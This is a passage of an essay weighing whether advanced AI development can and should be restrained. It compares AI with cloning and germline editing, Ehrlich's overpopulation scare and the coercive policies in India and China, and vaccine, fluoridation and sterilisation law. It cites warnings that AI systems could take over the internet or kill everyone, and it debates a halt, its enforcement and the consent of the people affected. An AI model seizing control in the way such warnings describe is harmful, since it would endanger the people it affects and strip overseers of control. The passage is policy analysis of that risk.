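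In vitro fertilisation would certainly be on such a list. It's the closest relative of cloning and germline editing, and in the early 1970s it faced many of the same objections. Critics said doctors were experimenting on children who couldn't consent. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the work, and the US government never paid for such research. A British physiologist, a doctor and a nurse went ahead with private money, and the first baby was born in 1978. She was healthy, and much of the opposition faded. Undark reports that IVF accounted for 2.6% of American births in 2023. Soviet biological weapons would also be on the list. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its programme.

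### Cloning, germline editing and AI compared

The restraint on cloning and germline editing worked for particular reasons, so the argument depends on whether those reasons also apply to AI:

| | Human cloning | Germline editing | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Small, as few people want it | Uncertain, and possibly large if it extends to enhancement | Already large, with products in daily use |
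| Military value | Almost none | None for about 20 years, if ever | High, for intelligence, cyber operations and weapons |
| Speed of results | Decades, since the child has to grow up | Decades | Months |
| Visibility | Easy to hide until a birth, and often afterwards | The same | Large data centres are visible, but their purpose is not |
| Capable actors | A modest number of laboratories | Many, since the equipment is cheap | A few companies at the frontier, and more later as costs fall |

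The comparison with AI is weakest on profit and speed. A company that stops developing AI gives up income this year to competitors who carry on. A country that edited its embryos today would not learn until the 2040s whether it had gained anything, and most people lose nothing from the ban because almost every couple at risk of passing on a disease can already use embryo testing. An advantage that arrives after five or six elections puts little pressure on a government now, which weakens Grace's use of germline editing as a case where countries hold back without an agreement even though it would make them more competitive.

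Maas reaches much the same conclusion in his essay for Verfassungsblog. In the cases he examines, actors were more likely to hold back on their own when a technology took a long time to develop without yielding profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled it, and when the public disliked it. He thinks these features are absent or weaker in AI.

The number of capable actors favours AI restraint more than people tend to assume. An entrepreneur who later co-founded Preventive estimated that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Any good fertility clinic working with a gene-editing laboratory could attempt it, yet the norm against it has mostly held. Training the most capable AI takes many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so a government would have far fewer places to watch, though it would still need to know what was happening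 inside them. AI Impacts points out that a half-built nuclear power station is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI system may look just like one updating a search engine.

The comparison also fails because a ban on AI may not be able to tolerate as many breaches. He Jiankui broke the rule against germline editing and three children have to live with the consequences, but the rule survived and the danger didn't spread to anyone else. For most technologies the harm grows with the amount of use, so a ban that is 95% effective prevents most of it. If a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a global disaster, as Aguirre believes, a ban with one serious breach might be as bad as no ban at all, and the level of restraint achieved in the precedents wouldn't be enough.

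### What advocates of restraint reply

Grace answers the point about profit by arguing that a machine that destroys its makers is not valuable. If people believed that superintelligence would probably kill them, they would have no more reason to build it than any other harmful and useless device, and they wouldn't need exceptional self-control to refrain. She compares this to the whole world managing not to eat sand. Aguirre similarly hopes that the United States and China will come to see AI as a race that kills the winner, as he thinks Washington and Moscow came to see nuclear war. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes restraint depend on agreement about the danger. With Dolly and He's experiment, nobody seriously disputed that the procedure was unsafe for the child, whereas people constantly dispute the danger from AI, including people who run AI companies.

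In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, answers the claim that competition makes restraint irrational. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other side does. Carlsmith uses an example of two rival countries to show that it need not be one. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

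Give extinction a value of 0 and a future that your country leads a value of 1. If the rival is rushing, getting there first is worth 0.5 to you, and letting the rival win is worth at most 0.4, so you should rush. Now suppose that the rival is going slowly. Rushing is still worth 0.5, but going slowly is worth 0.9 × m, where m is the value you place on a future that the two countries share. Going slowly is therefore better whenever

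m > 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56

So a country that thinks a shared future is at least 60% as good as a future it leads should hold back if it trusts the other side to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. It has two stable outcomes, and the players' expectations of each other determine which one they reach. Historical precedents can help in this way, because people who believe that nobody ever holds back have no reason to do so themselves. But the numbers are invented, and Carlsmith adds that a government that does not believe in the danger will rush whatever the others do.

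He also has a shorter period of restraint in mind than Aguirre. He doubts that countries could sustain a halt for decades, because many actors could develop AI, new political leaders might withdraw from an agreement, and inspectors would struggle to check for better algorithms. But he thinks a halt of a few years might still be very valuable. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both these deaths and the other existential risks, he calculates that a delay is worthwhile as long as each year of it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. On this view, the seven-month pause before Asilomar is a more useful precedent than a permanent ban on cloning.

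Aguirre also argues that people would give up much less than it seems, because they could keep AI tools that aren't general, highly capable and autonomous all at once. Biologists drew a similar line when they kept developing gene editing for living patients but refused to use it on embryos that would become children. In 2023 the FDA approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease. A ban is probably easier to keep when it leaves most of the benefits available, although Carlsmith suspects that forbidden AI systems will offer a good deal that tools can't. The permitted work can also weaken the ban. Doctors used base editing to treat patients with leukaemia and a baby with a rare metabolic disorder before researchers reported using it in embryos this year. Similarly, making permitted AI tools more efficient would also reduce the computation needed to build a forbidden system, so a fixed limit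 on computation would become less effective every year.

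## The overpopulation scare as a warning against emergency measures

The histories of cloning and germline editing suggest that people can hold a technology back. Opponents of restricting AI prefer to cite the overpopulation scare of the 1960s and 1970s, when respected scientists forecast that the world would soon have more people than it could feed, and many educated people believed it. Governments did terrible things to prevent this catastrophe, which never came. The governments of India and China shared the fear and practised population control on an enormous scale.

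### What Ehrlich predicted and proposed

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, became the best-known person warning of overpopulation. He wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) with his wife Anne, and opened it by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He said hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anybody did. The book sold three million copies, according to Demsas's *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026). Faster, Please!'s *America's worst public intellectual, RIP* counts about 20 appearances by Ehrlich on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* between 1968 and 1981.

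The alarm was older than the book. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* traces it back through two American bestsellers of 1948 to the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would always outgrow food. A stranger example appeared in the journal *Science* in 1960, as MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students fitted past figures for world population to a curve:

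N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people in year t. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and N goes to infinity. The paper gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster never revealed whether he meant this as a warning or a joke. For a while the actual population was above his curve, which gave 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4.1 billion. But the growth rate had peaked at about 2% a year in the late 1960s, and by 2020 the curve gave 27 billion when the actual population was 7.8 billion. When the predicted date passed this November, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

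Ehrlich wanted the United States to lower its own birth rate by compulsion if voluntary methods failed. Townhall's *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring* (2026) recounts that he proposed higher taxes on families for having children, taxes on cribs and nappies, payments to men who had themselves sterilised, and a powerful federal department to set the size of the population. He also discussed adding a sterilising drug to staple food or the water supply, though he wrote that no suitable drug existed.

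Ehrlich's proposals for poor countries were harsher. He thought the United States should stop sending food to countries he believed it could not save, including India. When an Indian minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, suggested sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to carry out the plan and should have offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause".

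### The harvests and the bet

The famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen. Plant breeders had developed short, sturdy wheat that could carry much more grain, and Indian farmers were planting it before his book came out. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Worldwide, the food supply per person has grown from roughly 2,300 calories a day in the late 1960s to more than 2,900, while the population has more than doubled. Townhall quotes figures of under 4 million famine deaths in the 1970s and under 2 million in the 1980s. War and bad government caused many of those deaths.

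In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether population growth would make raw materials scarcer. Ehrlich chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay Ehrlich for any rise in the inflation-adjusted price of the $1,000 basket by 1990, and Ehrlich would pay Simon for any fall. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the basket's inflation-adjusted price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon $576.07.

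Ehrlich lost the bet partly through bad luck. RealClearMarkets' *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature* (2026), which is otherwise scathing about him, concedes that the bet started at a peak in commodity prices and that he would have done much better between 1970 and 1980. The economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski calculated in 2010 that he would have won in about 61% of the ten-year periods since 1900. The harvests are much better evidence against him than the bet, because metal prices can't show whether people are starving.

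### India, 1975–77

In June 1975 a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice. She declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his causes.

*Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, a dialogue by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes how the sterilisation drive worked. Sanjay Gandhi gave each state's chief minister a quota, and officials who exceeded theirs won gold medals. Government employees lost pay and promotion until they had the operation or persuaded enough other people to have it. People needed a sterilisation certificate to renew a driving or rickshaw licence, or to get free hospital treatment. Police picked up poor men, including bachelors, at railway stations and bus stops. Demsas adds that some officials made ration cards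 conditional on sterilisation.

The Shah Commission, an inquiry that the next government set up, counted 2.6 million sterilisations in the year to March 1976 and 8.1 million the following year, nearly double the target. It also recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Nobody knows how many of the 10.7 million patients agreed freely, though Alexander thinks it was plausibly well under half.

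Foreign governments and agencies had encouraged India to limit its population. President Lyndon Johnson held back food shipments in the mid-1960s, partly to make India do more to lower its birth rate, and the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations funded family planning there. Alexander writes that the World Bank made its help during the Emergency conditional on more sterilisations. It is easier to document that the Bank encouraged India's efforts than that it set a formal condition. Its president, Robert McNamara, visited India in late 1976 and praised the government's determination. After the sterilisation drive collapsed, the *Washington Post* worried that it had set back efforts to limit India's population by a generation.

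Indira Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost, most heavily in the northern states where the drive had been most brutal. The following year, sterilisations fell below a million.

### China's one-child policy

China's government announced in 1980 that nearly all couples should have only one child. Local officials enforced the rule with fines, dismissals, compulsory sterilisation and forced abortions, and in 1983 alone doctors sterilised more than 20 million people. Many families wanted their only child to be a son. Breakthrough Journal's *The Cruelty Is the Point* cites an estimate of 20 million "missing girls", largely because of sex-selective abortion and infanticide.

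The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, in *Just One Child* (2008), gives a central part in the policy's origin to Song Jian, an engineer who designed control systems for missiles. At a conference in Helsinki in 1978 he met European control theorists who were applying their mathematics to population. Their work drew on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that used computer models to forecast global collapse. Back in China, Song and his colleagues projected the country's population a century ahead:

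| Births per woman | Projected population in 2080 |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | about 4.3 billion |
| 2.3 | about 2.1 billion |
| 1.5 | about 780 million |
| 1.0 | about 370 million |

They also calculated that China's ideal population was 650 to 700 million, so one child per couple looked like the only way to reach that number in time.

Song's model treated the birth rate as a setting the state could adjust, much as an engineer adjusts a missile's fins to correct its course. It left out what it would take to make a farming family with no pension give up the chance of a son. The data were also poor, because China had not held a census since 1964. According to Greenhalgh, social scientists who favoured milder limits could not match the prestige of missile science or the precision of its charts. Other scholars think Song had less influence, because senior officials were already promoting one-child families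 in 1979.

### How much did Ehrlich cause?

The dates count against some critics' claim that Ehrlich was directly responsible for these policies. Breakthrough Journal credits him with "inspiring" the one-child policy, and Alexander writes that his ideas led to several million forced sterilisations.

India began a national family planning programme in 1952, and some states were paying people to be sterilised by the end of that decade. Johnson's pressure on India and the Chandrasekhar proposal that Ehrlich endorsed both came before *The Population Bomb*. Indian doctors performed about 3 million sterilisations in 1972–73, more than in the first year of the Emergency. The number jumped later in the Emergency, when a government that had silenced the courts and newspapers set quotas and let officials use force. Matthew Connelly's history *Fatal Misconception* (2008) describes an international network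 of foundations, aid agencies and experts who had been promoting population control since the 1950s. Ehrlich was their loudest ally, but their work didn't depend on him.

The case against him is weaker still for China. Song took his models from control theorists and the Club of Rome. Whyte, Feng and Cai also show in *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy* (2015) that coercion there began before the policy. From the early 1970s, officials pressed couples, often by force, to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. Births per woman fell from nearly 6 in 1970 to fewer than 3 by 1979, and as much as three-quarters of the fall since 1970 came before the one-child policy. Whyte, Feng and Cai therefore reject the official claim that the policy prevented 400 million births. The demographer Daniel Goodkind has defended a similar figure, but he counts the effect of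 all China's birth restrictions since 1970.

A milder claim is reasonable. In *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, written for *Nature*, Dorling (2026) says that Ehrlich's emphasis on population influenced oppressive policies. Ehrlich probably also made cruelty easier for Americans to excuse. The warning for AI doesn't depend on how much he was to blame, because McNamara's praise and Song's charts are good evidence that fear of a catastrophe led intelligent people to support coercion, or at least to overlook it.

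### From Ehrlich to Yudkowsky

The comparison with AI became popular in the spring of 2023, after Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in *Time* that the likeliest result of building a superhuman AI was the death of everyone on Earth. Within days Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) called him a second Ehrlich. The essay's argument runs roughly as follows:

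1. Ehrlich and Yudkowsky both foretold disaster with great confidence and convinced many educated people.
2. Ehrlich was wrong, because people found ways to grow more food.
3. Governments that accepted his ideas did enormous harm.
4. Yudkowsky is wrong too, and slowing AI down would kill people whom new drugs could have saved.

Ehrlich's death in March 2026, at 93, revived the comparison between his warnings and those about AI. Faster, Please! suggested that a modern equivalent of Ehrlich's appearances on Carson's show would be Yudkowsky appearing on Jimmy Fallon's once or twice a year for a decade, with ten times Fallon's audience. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) printed his words above Greta Thunberg's on climate and Ehrlich's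 on famine.

On 18 November, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute to Ehrlich, and by early December his critics were attacking it. Demsas complained that the tribute gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph, put "failed predictions" in quotation marks and left out Ehrlich's support for forced sterilisation in India. His defenders see a scientist who accepted a duty to speak out. In Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, a colleague praised his "strong moral compass". Ehrlich said in 2023 that he had made mistakes "but no basic ones". The dispute was mainly about Ehrlich, but it is relevant to the argument about AI because it suggests that a famous forecaster can be badly wrong about millions of deaths and lose little standing among his colleagues.

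One can no longer assume, as the 2023 essay did, that no system of the kind Yudkowsky feared is "anywhere close to being built". *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) recalls that in 2022 sceptics were still pointing out that language models couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after somebody adds one to two. OpenAI now says that an unreleased model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, although the result needs independent checking. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a swarm of AI systems could be capable of taking over the internet within a year. Amodei may be wrong, and he has products to sell.

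The essay also objected that chess, Yudkowsky's favourite illustration, is a tidy game with fixed rules, unlike the real world. A reader replied that this explains why computers mastered chess first but doesn't show that they will never master anything messier. The sceptics' poor record of predicting AI capabilities shows only that confident reassurance is no more reliable than confident alarm, since more capable AI isn't necessarily dangerous.

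### What a failed prophecy proves

Issues & Insights argues that there is little need to worry about AI because experts have often predicted the end of the world and the world is still here. This argument relies on a base rate drawn from selected cases. Lists of false alarms leave out warnings that proved correct, such as those from epidemiologists who spent years warning of a pandemic before covid. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, argues that past mistakes are no reason to dismiss every such worry.

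A further problem is that warnings look false afterwards if people act on them. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit the gases. In a later NASA simulation of a world without controls, about two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. Most people now barely think about the ozone layer, so the episode is easy to remember as another panic.

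Suppose that experts issue 100 warnings, 10 of which would come true if everybody ignored them, and that governments act in time to prevent 8 of those 10 disasters. Someone who later counts only the 2 disasters that happened would conclude that 2% of warnings come true, although 10% would have come true if nobody had acted.

This doesn't vindicate Ehrlich. Neither India's sterilisations nor China's could have prevented the famine he predicted for the 1970s, and farmers and plant breeders were already raising harvests when he wrote.

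If a forecast of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be left to record it, so any list of such forecasts will show a success rate of zero, however dangerous the world is. Some philosophers reply that our survival is still evidence of low risk, because we were more likely to survive if the risk was low. Either way, this problem applies only to forecasts of events that leave no survivors. It doesn't apply to Ehrlich's forecast, because a famine that killed 300 million people would have left billions to record it.

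The overpopulation scare shows that eminent people can be completely wrong even when they have graphs to support them, which is a reason to ask any forecaster what would change their mind. We can't use it to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. The 2023 essay was right to demand a date after which Yudkowsky would admit he was mistaken. His warning is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, so another year without a catastrophe doesn't refute it. But a warning would deserve little trust if no observation could count against it, so people who warn of a catastrophe should say what they expect to see before it happens.

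Ehrlich was wrong, according to Simon, because shortages push up prices, and high prices reward people for finding more of a resource, using less of it or replacing it. Human ingenuity therefore worked against the danger. The most important difference with AI is that much of the ingenuity and nearly all of the money go into making systems more capable, which is the source of the danger if the warnings are right. Some researchers do work on making AI safe, and companies lose customers when their products misbehave, but anyone who draws reassurance about AI from the case of food would have to show that this work is keeping pace.

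### Alexander's dialogue

Alexander's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* discusses the moral side of the story. (The Buck of the title is Carrie Buck, whose forced sterilisation the US Supreme Court upheld in 1927.) One of its three characters, Beroe, defends a voluntary eugenics of sperm banks, payments and free contraception. Another, Adraste, would keep the subject taboo, because Galton's voluntary proposals ended in forced operations and new ones probably would too. She adds that the people responsible were educated Westerners impressed with their own intelligence, and that she would oppose any other idea with such a record.

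Alexander interrupts to say that she would lose that bet, because she doesn't want to ban environmentalism. Galton died before most of the abuses and hadn't called for them, yet University College London removed his name from a building in 2020. Ehrlich openly called for coercion and kept receiving prizes for decades after the Emergency. Beroe concludes that if forced sterilisation discredits eugenics, it should discredit environmentalism ten times over. Adraste answers that anyone can tell saving whales from sterilising Indians. Beroe agrees, and asks that sperm banks be distinguished from the forced sterilisation of asylum inmates in the same way.

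Beroe has the stronger argument, though her "ten times" depends on blaming Ehrlich for much more than he caused. An abuse discredits an idea to the extent that the idea required it. Ehrlich's plan for India required sterilising people, which clean water does not. By this standard, India's Emergency can't discredit the belief that AI is dangerous, any more than the sterilisation laws can discredit the wish to build AGI. The Emergency can discredit particular proposals if they would use similar means.

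Beroe accepts a weaker form of Adraste's point, that some plans, such as giving a well-meaning dictator absolute power, have gone wrong so often that we should distrust the next one however good it sounds. She says that past atrocities "cast deontological shadows", meaning that they justify firm rules against similar behavior. But she wants those rules to restrict actions and hardly ever speech, because people who can't discuss an idea can't find out that it is mistaken. Alexander endorses this.

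The third character, Coria, argues that Ehrlich did nothing wrong, given what he believed. He thought overpopulation would end the world, the trends of the time supported him, and he took his case to governments instead of acting alone. We let governments do many things that would be crimes if a private person did them, such as taking property or, during covid, confining people to their homes. If Ehrlich had been right, sterilisation would have saved the world. Coria thinks Ehrlich's mistake reflects on his intelligence, not his morals.

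People are partly responsible for what they believe, especially when they recommend force because of it. Coria is right that it would be unfair to judge Ehrlich by harvests he hadn't seen, but new wheat was already in Indian fields in 1968, and someone proposing to sterilise millions of people had a duty to find out what it might do. He also had decades to reconsider, yet in 2015 he said that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today".

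Coria's appeal to legitimate government doesn't fit the facts well. During the worst of the sterilization drive, Indian voters couldn't remove the government, newspapers couldn't report freely and many opposition leaders were in prison. Indians voted the government out at the next election. Ehrlich was lobbying American politicians, who would never have to answer to the people being sterilized.

Alexander rejects Coria's conclusion but admits that it bothers him. He struggles to find a position between hers and a libertarianism that lets the state do almost nothing. Part of the answer is to ask how good the odds of success must be before a government may do harm that is certain.

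### The arithmetic of an emergency

A government that cares only about outcomes should take an emergency measure when

p × e × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster if nobody acts, e is the share of the expected loss that the measure would prevent, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the harm that the measure is certain to do. Warnings tend to dwell on p and L. A measure can fail on e or C even if the warning is true.

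In an example with invented numbers, a famine would kill 300 million people, and a sterilisation drive would prevent 1% of those deaths. The drive would forcibly sterilise 5 million people. If we count each forced operation as a tenth as bad as a death, the harm from the operations, C, is equivalent to 500,000 deaths.

| Probability of the famine | Deaths prevented on average | Worth it on these numbers? |
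|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 million | Yes |
| 20% | 600,000 | Just |
| 10% | 300,000 | No |

The decision is to go ahead if the probability is above one in six, so someone as sure as Ehrlich would go ahead and someone who thought Ehrlich was probably exaggerating would not.

Even for someone confident that the famine was coming, the case for force depends on there being no better alternative. Suppose that free contraception and better seed would have prevented 0.9% of the deaths without forcing anyone. Force would then add only 0.1 percentage points, or 300,000 lives if the famine were certain, and would not be worth it at any probability. The assumption that force could prevent 1% of the deaths was also far too generous. If every sterilization in the drive's worst year had prevented a birth within five years, India would have had about 8 million fewer people out of more than 600 million. A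 famine due in the 1970s would still have come, because those 8 million would all have been small children, who eat very little.

For AI, estimates of p vary widely. The Irish Times reports that nine forecasters gave a 30.5% probability that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records, gave a 0.38% probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The first figure is about 80 times the second, though the questions and dates differed. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper's readers that people can learn little about the world from such predictions. Alexander's own estimate is between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

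Suppose that a halt to the most advanced AI would remove a tenth of the risk, and that the delay to new medicines would cause a million deaths. With 8 billion people at stake, the halt would save about 3 million lives on average at the lowest of these estimates and about 267 million at the highest, Alexander's one in three. Both figures exceed the million deaths from delay. The inputs are open to dispute, but the 2023 essay's point about drugs can't settle the matter by itself, because deaths from delay have to be compared with the deaths a halt might prevent.

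It is worrying how easily the halt passes. At a probability of 20%, a measure that removed just 1% of the risk would save an expected 16 million lives, so a government could use the same calculation to defend a war that killed 10 million people. Nobody can measure a 1% reduction in a risk like this, and the attempt to reduce it might even increase it, for example by driving research into secret military laboratories. *enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Pinker cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a case where fear of a hypothetical disaster did harm. The war killed a great many people, and the weapons used to justify it turned out not to exist.

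### Bodies and companies

Rights are one answer to arithmetic of this kind. On the strictest view, a government may not forcibly sterilise anybody, however good the total looks. On a more moderate view, it may violate such a right only if the benefit is many times greater than the harm, so that

p × e × L > k × C

with k well above 1. If k is 10, the sterilisation drive fails even at a 90% probability of famine, because 2.7 million is less than 5 million. No formula supplies the right value of k, and people who agree about the risk may disagree about it.

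The moral reason for the extra demand is that the people who bear the harm aren't the ones who get the benefit. A labourer whom police dragged from a railway station to be sterilised lost his fertility so that somebody else might eat better. The practical reason, which should persuade even those who care only about outcomes, is that frightened governments overestimate p and e and underestimate harm to people with no influence. A firm rule protects against those errors in a way that a more careful calculation can't, because the same governments would be doing the calculating.

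Most proposals for restricting AI don't come near this limit. They would restrict companies, not people's bodies, and governments already forbid companies to sell untested drugs or fly uncertified aircraft. AI companies can also hire lawyers and lobby legislators, which the men at the railway stations could not do. The ozone agreement is a closer precedent for such rules than the Emergency. It made a small number of chemical companies stop producing profitable gases, and most of them profited from selling substitutes. It is less clear whether AI has an adequate substitute, and a long halt would cost far more than replacing the gases did.

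The comparison with population control becomes more serious when it turns to enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That could kill the people inside and might start a war, so it needs a much stronger justification than refusing a company a licence. If dangerous AI could be trained on ordinary computers, enforcing a ban would mean monitoring what millions of people do at home. Supporters of a treaty reply, correctly, that every law ultimately depends on force. But sterilisation in India began with advice and payments, and officials turned to force when those did not produce the numbers they wanted.

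Emergency measures also tend to outlast the emergency. China's leaders said in 1980 that a different policy might be possible in about 30 years. By the early 1990s, births per woman had fallen below the level needed to replace the population, but the government kept the one-child rule until the end of 2015. By then, hundreds of thousands of officials had jobs enforcing it. A moratorium on AI could avoid this by having an expiry date, so that its supporters would have to make their case again using what researchers had learned in the meantime.

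## Public-health mandates and human experiments as standards of consent

Even a temporary moratorium on AI would bind billions of people who never agreed to it. Releasing transformative AI would also change their lives without their agreement. Nobody can ask all 8 billion people for consent, and their answers would conflict.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everybody in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman, Häggström writes, has asked few or none of the people whose lives OpenAI's models might put at risk.

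Public-health law and research ethics offer rival standards of consent for decisions about transformative AI. Public-health law lets a government impose a measure on people who refuse it, if the measure meets certain conditions. Research ethics, which took shape after doctors abused the people they studied, starts from the rule that nobody may experiment on a person without consent.

### A five-dollar fine

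Smallpox broke out in Boston in 1901 and infected about 1,600 people over two years, killing 270. In February 1902 the board of health in neighbouring Cambridge ordered residents to get vaccinated unless they had been vaccinated within the past five years. Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran pastor who said that vaccination had made him very ill as a child in Sweden, refused, and a court fined him $5. He appealed to the US Supreme Court, which ruled against him in 1905 by seven votes to two.

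The ruling, *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, limited what health officials could do. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a community may protect itself against an epidemic, but that the measure must have a real connection to the danger. Courts could intervene if officials went far beyond what safety required, or if vaccination would seriously harm a particular person. The state's highest court had also said that officials couldn't vaccinate anybody by force, and that the worst Jacobson faced was the fine. In practice, officials sometimes did use force, as in Boston, where police held down homeless men while doctors vaccinated them.

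The Cambridge order was defensible for several reasons. Doctors had a century of evidence that vaccination prevented smallpox, and vaccination was a small burden compared with a disease that killed about one in six people it infected. An elected legislature had given the board its power, and Jacobson could challenge the order in court. The board could withdraw the order once the outbreak ended.

In the autumn of 1901, nine children in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after vaccination, probably because the vaccine was contaminated. Congress responded in 1902 by requiring vaccine makers to hold a licence.

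### A measure nobody can refuse

Jacobson could pay a fine and stay unvaccinated, but people can avoid fluoride in the public water supply only by buying bottled water or an expensive filter. This makes fluoridation a closer parallel to the release of a powerful AI system than the vaccine mandate is.

Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to fluoridate its water in January 1945. Researchers planned to compare its children's teeth with those of children in nearby Muskegon for 15 years, but Muskegon began fluoridating in 1951 to get the same benefit. Tooth decay fell by about 60% among Grand Rapids children born after fluoridation began. Supporters argue that fluoridation brings a large benefit for a tiny burden, especially to children who rarely see a dentist. They can't argue that people who refuse fluoride endanger their neighbours, because tooth decay, unlike smallpox, isn't contagious.

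The evidence for that argument has weakened. Most people now use fluoride toothpaste, and a 2024 Cochrane review of the evidence found that in studies since 1975 fluoridation prevented only about a quarter of a decayed baby tooth per child. In August 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that children exposed to more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre of water tend to have lower IQs. It couldn't tell whether 0.7 milligrams, the target for American water systems, does any harm. Taylor and colleagues pooled the research in *JAMA Pediatrics* in January 2025 and estimated a loss of 1.63 IQ points for each extra milligram per litre in a child's urine. None of their 74 studies came from the United States, and they rated 52 of them at high risk of bias.

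In 2025 Utah and then Florida became the first states to ban water fluoridation. Utah's ban overrode voters in two counties, who had approved fluoridation in 2000, so a ban can also take a decision away from the people it affects. The Canadian city of Calgary stopped fluoridating its water in 2011. Researchers later found tooth decay in about 65% of its seven-year-olds, compared with 55% in Edmonton, which had continued, and Calgary resumed in 2025.

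A city can stop adding fluoride to its water, but that wouldn't restore any IQ points children had lost, if fluoride does lower IQ. The gap between reversing a policy and reversing its effects is wider with AI. A company can withdraw a chatbot quickly, but it can't recall weights it has published or undo what a system has already done.

### Carrie Buck

In 1927 the Supreme Court used the vaccination ruling to approve forced sterilisation in the case of Carrie Buck. She had grown up with foster parents in Charlottesville, Virginia, and had done ordinary work at school until they took her out after the sixth grade. At 17 she became pregnant, and she later said that their nephew had raped her. Her foster parents had her committed to the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, where her mother was already an inmate.

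The Colony's superintendent wanted a test case for Virginia's new sterilisation law, and a family with three supposedly defective generations suited him. At the trial a social worker testified that Carrie's daughter Vivian, not yet eight months old, had a look that was "not quite normal", but couldn't explain what it was. The historian Paul Lombardo later showed that Carrie's own lawyer, who called no witnesses for her, had sat on the Colony's board and supported sterilising its inmates.

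Carrie Buck lost *Buck v. Bell* in the Supreme Court by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes", and *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* was the only precedent he cited. The Virginia Colony sterilised her in October 1927. Her daughter Vivian made her school's honour roll before she died of an intestinal illness at eight. The ruling gave legal cover to many of the roughly 60,000 sterilisations that American states carried out.

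Holmes had his facts wrong, but his analogy between vaccination and sterilisation would have failed even if he had been right about all three generations. Harlan upheld the fine in *Jacobson* because an unvaccinated person could infect others during an epidemic. Holmes replaced this with a much wider principle. He reasoned that the nation may ask its best citizens to die in war, so it may ask a smaller sacrifice of people who drain its strength. Holmes feared that Carrie Buck might have children whom the state would have to support, but the birth of a child does not injure the neighbours. Nothing in *Jacobson* applies to her, because she posed no risk of contagion.

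Other differences made the result crueller. Carrie Buck couldn't pay a fine to avoid the operation, which was permanent. The Cambridge order covered the whole city, including the officials who made it, while Virginia's law applied only to inmates of state institutions.

Both sides of the AI debate can make Holmes's mistake, companies by arguing that the benefits to humanity entitle them to endanger people who haven't agreed, and governments by claiming that survival justifies whatever they decide to do. Harlan's narrower principle supports a halt more than a release, because it allows the public to stop someone from endangering others but gives a private company no right to endanger the public for the public's own good. If the danger from superintelligence is real, a laboratory building it is like the man who refuses vaccination during an epidemic.

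### From Nuremberg to the review board

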